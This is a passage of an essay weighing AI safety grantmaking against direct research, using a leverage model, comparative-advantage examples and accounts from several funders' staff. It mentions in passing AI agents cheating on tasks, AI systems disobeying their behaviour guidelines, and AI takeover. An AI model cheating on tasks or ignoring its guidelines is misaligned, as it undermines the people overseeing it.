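Grantmaking seems to suit this division of labour, but good judgement about research may depend on having done research recently. Someone who last trained a model in 2024 may have a poor sense of which experiments are now easy, or where an AI agent is likely to cheat. If so, the judgement that makes a technical grantmaker valuable will slowly fade too, and that may matter more than the loss of coding skill. None of these studies tested whether judgement fades in this way.

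Researchers who stay in direct work also get daily practice at working with AI. In a pilot experiment, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people either Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and gave them eight hours to make a training program run faster. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight. A researcher who returned to direct work in 2028 would have missed several such changes. But those who stayed would also have had to keep relearning how to use their tools, so the returning researcher's disadvantage might not last long.

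Contacts and a reputation for honesty should stay valuable as long as people decide whom to hire and fund. Grantmakers build both, but so do founders and research managers.

### Research first or grantmaking first?

In its general review, 80,000 Hours advises most people to become experts before they become grantmakers. Someone who wants to make AI safety grants might work in technical safety, become a manager at an AI lab, and then move to a funder. 80,000 Hours says this isn't always necessary but is often the best way to learn enough about the field.

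At least one of the four graduates whom Luke Muehlhauser, posting as lukeprog, named as successful hires already had some relevant experience, so the four may not all be counterexamples. Julian Hazell had been a research fellow and research assistant at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a think tank, according to his Coefficient Giving staff biography.

Technical grantmaking is harder to enter without a research background. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* advertises a temporary fellowship for junior grantmakers on Mendel's team. Evidence of technical knowledge, such as published papers or a job at a safety organisation, helps applicants, though it matters slightly less for generalists. Mendel and Max Nadeau, another mentor, both did research before becoming grantmakers.

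People who start with research also keep more options open. A researcher can become a grantmaker later, and their research experience will probably help them get the job. A graduate who goes straight to a funder doesn't build technical skills, so they may find it hard to switch to research in their late twenties.

Short AI timelines, like those Muehlhauser reported among AI company employees, weaken the case for doing research before grantmaking. Suppose a graduate could start grantmaking now and do 1 unit of good a year, or spend two years in research at half a unit a year and then do 1.4 units a year as a better grantmaker. If their work matters for only three more years, starting now gives 3 units and research first gives 2.4. The two plans are equal at four and a half years, and over ten years research first gives 12.2 units, compared with 10 for starting now.

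Hardly anyone can be sure which case is true. If the graduate thinks two years and fifteen years are equally likely, research first still comes out ahead, because it gains so much in the longer case. It loses that lead if a year of work is more than about four times as valuable when time is short. Some people in AI safety would say it is, since they think a few decisions in the next two years could determine how everything else goes.

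The same reasoning makes skill loss less important for an experienced researcher. If AI automates most research by 2028, the skills a researcher loses while working at a funder would soon have lost much of their value anyway. If automation takes until 2040, the researcher has plenty of time to relearn them. The loss matters most if automation comes between those dates and the researcher returns when their skills would be useful for only another two or three years, because they would spend one of those years catching up.

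### Grantmaking part-time

Part-time grantmaking might avoid much of the loss. Someone who spends ten hours a week on it still has three-quarters of a normal working week for research and can keep publishing. 80,000 Hours says several people have informally advised philanthropists or received regranting funds, which a donor lets someone else distribute.

Part-time grantmaking probably preserves technical skill, since the person keeps using it, but it loses some of the value of full-time grantmaking. Ten hours a week may be enough to judge a few proposals in a familiar area, but is unlikely to be enough to find a founder and help build an organisation, or to learn how ten organisations work internally. Part-time grantmakers also have to judge their colleagues and competitors, so funders need to exclude them from decisions that could benefit their own research.

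For a researcher who is unsure, a fixed period of full-time grantmaking may be better than either a few hours a week or a permanent move. The Survival and Flourishing Fund takes people on for a month or two, and the MATS fellowship offers a longer trial. Researchers would lose little skill in a few months, and they could find out whether they can tolerate reading other people's research plans instead of having their own. Before accepting a permanent job, a researcher could also ask their current employer for a year's leave, as many National Science Foundation program officers do, so that they have a post to return to.

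## Personal fit and what people who changed jobs report

The estimates so far are for typical people in each job, but few people choosing a career are typical. Personal fit is how productive someone would be in a job over the long term, compared with the other people likely to take it. Comparative advantage also depends on what each of those people could do instead.

### Why the better grantmaker might do research

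Suppose a funder is hiring one grantmaker and a nonprofit is hiring one researcher. Maya and Tom are the only candidates for either job. The table shows how much good each of them would do in a year in each job.

| | Grantmaking | Research |
|---|---|---|
| Maya | 10 | 8 |
| Tom | 7 | 2 |

Maya is a better grantmaker than Tom, and she would do more good in grantmaking than in research. But if she becomes the grantmaker, Tom has to be the researcher, and together they do 12 units of good. If they swap, Maya does 2 units less and Tom does 5 more, for a total of 15, so Maya has a comparative advantage in research.

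80,000 Hours' *Should you play to your comparative advantage when choosing your career?* describes a real choice of this kind from the organisation's early days, when Benjamin Todd and someone called Matt were each deciding whether to run it or take a well-paid job and donate. They expected Todd to run it better and Matt to earn more, so Todd became chief executive. This arrangement was better even if Todd would have done more good by earning when his options were considered separately from Matt's.

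These results depend on how many posts the funder has to fill and what Tom is willing to do. If there are two empty posts, Maya and Tom should both become grantmakers, for a total of 17. Coefficient says it often fills fewer posts than it planned, so people who meet its bar may not need to leave room for each other. If Tom insists on the research job whatever Maya does, she should take the grantmaking job.

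The best choice of job also depends on which skills are scarce. *Comparative advantage in the talent market* gives the example of a biologist who is also an experienced campaigner against factory farming. She should normally research meat substitutes and leave campaigning to a less experienced activist, but not if the world has plenty of such researchers and too few activists.

Applicants can rarely fill in a table like Maya and Tom's, because they don't know who else has applied. West (2022), in *Comparative advantage does not mean doing the thing you're best at*, found that the theory misled job candidates more often than it helped them. He advises candidates to apply and let the employer compare them.

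Someone with a job offer can ask the employer how much better a fit they are than the next-best candidate, and what that candidate would do if not hired. 80,000 Hours also suggests asking how large a yearly donation the employer would accept in place of the hire. That is a poor question for a funder that already has more money than it can spend, because such a funder might turn down a very large donation to keep a fairly ordinary grantmaker.

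### Average and exceptional researchers

Research output is very unequal. *Gini coefficient of scientists and universities* (2026), an analysis of Google Scholar data, found that the top 10% of scientists at a university receive about 65% of its citations, while the bottom half receive about 3%. The average scientist in the top tenth therefore has over 100 times as many citations as the average scientist in the bottom half. Publications are less unequal. *Top performers and top journals* (2026) found that a tenth of scientists in Poland produce about half of the country's research output, which is about nine times as much per person as the other nine-tenths.

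Citations probably exaggerate the differences in ability, because scientists tend to cite papers that are already famous. In *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science*, Bertolotti, Myers and Tham (2025) instead asked American professors how much salary they would give up for more research money or fewer administrative duties. A professor who would give up a lot of salary for research money presumably expects to do a lot with it. By this measure, the professor at the 90th percentile of a broad field was about 52 times as productive as the one at the 10th. The ratio fell to about 29 when they compared professors within narrower fields and adjusted for other differences. These figures reflect what professors believe about themselves, and Bertolotti and colleagues treat them as upper bounds.

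Some of the inequality in people's output is luck. 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity?* (2021) points out that lottery results are very unequal too. The inequality should therefore affect a person's choice of career only as far as they can predict how well they will do. Some prediction is possible in science, where scores in the International Mathematical Olympiad at school predict later publications, and early-career performance predicts lifetime publications even after allowing for luck. 80,000 Hours concludes that moving to a field where you are at the 90th or 95th percentile, instead of the 80th, could multiply your expected output several times.

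In the leverage formula, this inequality affects q, the quality of the funded people's work relative to your own. The table uses the middle case for a grantmaker who directs $20 million a year, with a 50% chance that the post would otherwise stay empty. Direct work scores 0.7.

| Your research output, compared with the people you would fund | Score for grantmaking |
|---|---|
| Half as much | 6.0 |
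| The same | 3.0 |
| Twice as much | 1.5 |
| Four times as much | 0.75 |
| Ten times as much | 0.3 |

The two careers tie when you are a little over four times as productive as your grantees. An exceptional researcher is also harder to replace. If nobody could make up for any of their work, direct work would score 1, and the careers would tie at three times the grantees' productivity.

The table is based on the assumption that everyone would be an equally good grantmaker, which is false. Someone whose research is average may also be bad at judging other people's, and a brilliant researcher may notice ideas that nobody else would fund. Nobody seems to have measured how much grantmakers differ in skill.

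Unequal output also makes it more valuable to find the right people to fund. Bertolotti and colleagues estimate that dividing American science's existing resources better could bring the same gains as increasing its funding by about 40%. But they found it hard to predict who had too much money or time, and who had too little, from researchers' observable features. A grantmaker would face the same difficulty.

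### A test proposed in 2025

Catherine Brewer, a grantmaker on Open Philanthropy's AI governance team, suggested a simpler way to choose in *A personal take on why (and why not) to work on AI*, published in 2025 while her employer was hiring. The underlying idea, which she credits to Jake Mendel, is that grantmakers influence the shape of the whole field but have little control over how the work gets done, while direct workers have a lot of control over their own work but little influence on the field's shape.

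Brewer recommends direct work to people who have a very firm view about which problem matters most, think the details matter so much that doing the work themselves is much better than finding someone else to do it, and have reason to think they would be extremely good at it. She writes that other people should at least consider grantmaking, for example if they could probably find others whose work would be "within an order of magnitude or two" as good as their own.

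That range is very wide, from a factor of ten to a factor of 100, so Brewer's threshold includes people who could only find grantees a hundredth as good as themselves. A budget of $20 million pays for about 80 person-years. If each is worth a hundredth of one of yours, they add up to 0.8 of your years, barely more than the 0.7 for direct work, before allowing for anything that would have happened without you.

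After those discounts, grantees a hundredth as good as you give a score of only 0.07 even in the favourable case. Grantees a tenth as good give 0.7 in the favourable case, an exact tie, and 0.3 in the middle one. So a grantmaker with $20 million can accept grantees about a tenth as good as themselves at worst, and only on optimistic assumptions. On the same assumptions, someone who moved $100 million could accept grantees about a fiftieth as good. However, Brewer says "consider", which is a lower bar than taking the job.

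Adding up person-years also works badly for research that, unlike a set of small experiments, can't be divided among many people. A hundred mediocre mathematicians may never find a proof that one excellent mathematician would find.

I'm less convinced by the condition about having a firm view. People can be certain about the wrong problem, and if they followed the test, they would spend years on it. Strong opinions can also make someone a better grantmaker. Mendel's views on interpretability and theory helped Coefficient fund areas that his colleagues knew less well.

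Brewer thinks people often choose direct work for bad reasons, such as assuming they would dislike grantmaking without having tried anything like it. She also thinks it is usually unhelpful to ask whether the funder could hire someone just as good. But in the middle case the answer can decide which career does more good, so the question is still worth asking.

She advises some people not to apply, including those who want to spend most of their time on research questions, need quick and reliable feedback, or would find it very stressful to mix money with their social life. She also warned that the funder was slow compared with startups, but withdrew this in May 2026.

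Someone might also take the job to change the funder's strategy. Brewer says colleagues listened to her even when she was very junior, and she wrote a request for proposals in her first year. A commenter in *When should someone who cares a lot about GCRs decide not to* (global catastrophic risks) expected that a new junior employee would be unlikely to shift the organisation's worldview much. Both could be right, since writing one request for proposals is much easier than changing a large funder's worldview.

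### Who publishes these accounts

About ten people have written publicly about joining or leaving AI safety funders. Their accounts are good evidence of what the work is like day to day, what they found hard and whether the job suited them. They aren't good evidence of which career does more good, because none of these people knows what they would have achieved in the other one.

The accounts are also a biased sample. Brewer and Mendel both wrote theirs to attract applicants. Someone who left a funder on bad terms has a good reason to keep quiet, since they may need a grant from it later. Employers can review even friendly farewells, and one of the people below showed his to the communications staff at both his old and new workplaces. People who like working ideas out at length are also more likely to publish a long post about their career, so people who missed research may be overrepresented.

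### Ajeya Cotra

Ajeya Cotra spent more than six years at Open Philanthropy before she made any grants, mostly researching when powerful AI might arrive and what it might do. She mentions in *New roles on my team* that she started making grants in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. FTX's foundation had promised money to hundreds of people who might never receive it. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that she made about 50 emergency grants in roughly six weeks.

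In late 2023 she took over the technical AI safety grants, after everyone who had previously worked on them had left. She thought most earlier decisions had depended on whether the applicant seemed to be a good researcher who cared about AI safety. She wanted to be able to explain how each line of research would help prevent an AI takeover, and to give a proper answer if someone asked why interpretability had achieved so little in four years.

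Cotra found that forming such views changed the details of her decisions and helped her work with researchers on better versions of their ideas. She also acknowledged the drawbacks. It takes a lot of time, during which the funder gives away less money, and the funder will probably still want to diversify its grants afterward.

As a compromise, she decided most renewals fairly quickly, using the usual rules of thumb, and put her effort into one narrow request for proposals for benchmarks that measure what AI agents can do. The request described the properties of a good benchmark and included good and bad examples, along with a warning that applicants' tasks were probably too easy. Open Philanthropy made $25 million in grants through it, and another $2–3 million through a broader call for evidence about AI's effects on the world.

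Cotra is fairly happy with the result. She admits a critic could say that with less effort per grant she might have funded twice as much, across ten areas. The choice of subject looks good in 2026, when people follow AI progress partly through the length of tasks agents can complete. It's harder to say whether she needed such a deep investigation to choose it.

The job made her lonely. Her manager, Holden Karnofsky, used to argue with her about the substance of her work, but he left around the time she moved into grantmaking. The remaining leaders let her try her approach but had little time to debate it. She struggled to hire people for a plan she hadn't fully worked out, and was a perfectionist as a manager. Several colleagues helped with the benchmark grants, and she suspects she might have been quicker alone. In September 2024 she began four months of leave.

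Cotra then returned to the same funder and spent most of 2025 advising Emily Oehlsen, its new head of work on catastrophic risks. She found that she worked more than before her leave and that it felt easier. A different manager and role had fixed much of the problem, so grantmaking was not the only cause.

But she still wanted more depth, and after a trial at METR she moved there. She says that if she were starting again, she would probably apply to an AI safety group instead of Open Philanthropy. About six months after leaving, she wrote that the move hadn't ended her doubts about whether she was working on the right thing. A close team had helped, especially a co-author who sat beside her while they wrote. She also still thought that Open Philanthropy's best work did a great deal of good, so she seems to prefer research mainly because it suits her.

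### Holden Karnofsky

Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy and helped run it until July 2023 (Berger 2024, *Holden Karnofsky is Leaving Open Phil for the Carnegie Endowment*). Early in 2023 he announced a leave of absence to try working directly on AI safety. He wanted to start with safety standards, under which AI companies would agree not to build or release systems that an evaluation had found too dangerous.

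He gave two reasons. He was very worried that AI powerful enough to transform the world might arrive within the decade, and thought he might be able to help more directly than through grants. He had also always hoped to build several organisations instead of running one indefinitely.

The announcement puzzled at least one commenter, who thought Karnofsky already had a lot of leverage over AI safety where he was. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune Open Philanthropy was helping to give away, agreed about the leverage but was "somewhat relieved" by the decision. He wrote that Karnofsky had a vast amount of knowledge he could apply directly, and that people like that were in "shockingly short supply".

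Moskovitz was arguing from comparative advantage. The funder had been discussing how to run without Karnofsky since 2018, and Alexander Berger was already co-chief executive, so it had someone ready to take over. An ordinary grantmaker whose post might stay empty is in a different position. Even so, Karnofsky's departure left Cotra without the manager who knew enough to argue with her, and a succession plan couldn't replace that.

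Karnofsky left his job at Open Philanthropy in April 2024 but stayed on its board for the time being. He joined the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, to work on early warning signs of dangerous AI capabilities. He was no longer much involved in grants by then and wanted to avoid confusion about this, partly because he was married to the president of a major AI company. He also wanted to get away from the power dynamics of philanthropy.

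### Two grantmakers who stayed in the profession

Julian Hazell wanted to work in AI safety and became a grantmaker because it was the only job in the field available to him and he was running out of savings. He has since moved from Coefficient to another funder, and he still thinks people underrate grantmaking as a career. He could have gone into policy research instead, so his move is some evidence that he means it. But people who are happy in a profession and good at it are also likely to think it is important.

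Hazell dislikes some parts of grantmaking. He says it will frustrate people who want to spend six months on a single question, because grantmakers cover a lot of ground and often have to defer to others. They also can't always fund work they believe in.

Mendel's account is the most useful comparison with Cotra's, because he took a job on the technical team she had led. He joined from Apollo Research in November 2024, according to his Coefficient Giving staff profile, *Jake Mendel*. In *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving*, he says he had been about as much of a research type as anyone could be, working at random hours, mostly on whatever theoretical mathematics interested him. Now he has a manager, a team and a list of things to do, and enjoys it more than he expected. He likes seeing people give talks at conferences they couldn't have attended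 without his grant, and hearing that someone has found a job at an organisation he helped to expand.

Mendel and Cotra both came from research, so a research background alone doesn't predict who will like the job. They seem to differ in how much depth they need. Mendel is content to discuss strategy with researchers and leave the technical details to them, whereas Cotra wants to follow each argument through to the counterarguments. Mendel also had an attentive manager while he was learning the work. His post covers only his first year, though, and Cotra's difficulties took a while to build up.

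### Joe Carlsmith's move to Anthropic

Joe Carlsmith also left Open Philanthropy for direct work, but he had been a researcher there, so his move is little evidence about grantmaking. For almost seven years he investigated questions such as whether advanced AI systems might seek power. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) calls it a privilege to have had time to work out what he thought. Open Philanthropy could evidently offer the depth that Cotra missed, though not easily to someone managing a portfolio of grants.

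He went to Anthropic to help write the document that describes how its Claude models should behave. He thought his background suited the task, and he wanted closer contact with how companies build AI. He wasn't sure the decision was right. One objection he takes seriously is that most of the danger may come from AI systems that don't follow such a document, in which case improving its contents would help less.

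Carlsmith also worried about the drawbacks of working at an AI company. His equity might make him reluctant to harm Anthropic's business, and the company has to approve what he writes about his work there. He also worried that his presence might make people trust the company more than they should. A researcher who turns down a grantmaking job to join an AI company avoids the awkwardness of controlling other people's funding but faces these conflicts instead.

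### The managers of the Long-Term Future Fund

The Long-Term Future Fund relied mainly on people who made grants for a few hours a week alongside another job. Its former chair, Asya Bergal, writes in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (abergal, 2023) that most of those who left did so to put their other work first. Her own main job was at Open Philanthropy.

Applications to the fund had grown from 211 in 2020 to 878 in the year to March 2023. Managers who used to discuss grants together increasingly assessed them alone, and in Bergal's words a "lively epistemic forum" had become a "solitary grantmaking machine." She had trouble recruiting replacements and admitted that she wasn't very persuasive, because she doubted that people doing good direct work should take on the extra job.

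One former manager, Adam Gleave, later made grants through Manifund, where he could choose which projects to look at and when. He seems to have disliked the steady queue of applications more than grantmaking itself. Another, Rebecca Kagan, left because of her duties on a charity's board after FTX collapsed. She chose not to return because she had become sceptical of busy people moving money largely within their own social circles, with little supervision. She wanted the fund to hire managers with more time, even if they had less expertise.

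The remaining managers have decided to close the fund. One of them explains in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that they have other work that feels more impactful, and that some of the most exciting grants created legal trouble for the charity that housed the fund. The manager also argues that full-time grantmaking is a poor way to develop deep views, because grantmakers spend too little time building organisations or doing technical work. Several managers plan to keep making grants part-time elsewhere.

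*EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* announces that the fund's successor will instead have a new full-time team. That should help with the slow replies Bergal apologised for, and full-time staff can work through many small applications more easily. But they won't get the daily contact with research that the departing managers valued.

### Refusals and awkward friendships

Rejecting proposals is an unpleasant part of grantmaking, and Hazell found it worst when one might have been good enough but nobody had time to assess it. A careless email from a grantmaker can also alarm people, so he had to choose his words carefully. He met fewer dishonest applicants than he had feared.

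Brewer found the change in her social life jarring. She might think she was on a friendly walk and then realise the other person was pitching a project. People also had new reasons to care what she thought of their work, and some might blame her for mistakes by the funder that she could not have prevented. She thinks a new grantmaker can avoid the worst of this by preparing for it.

Direct workers have awkward relationships too, but they can usually socialize with other researchers without either side wondering about a grant. Of the people who left grantmaking, only Karnofsky gave the power that comes with money as a reason. None said they quit because they were tired of turning people down, though people who quit for that reason may not have written about it.
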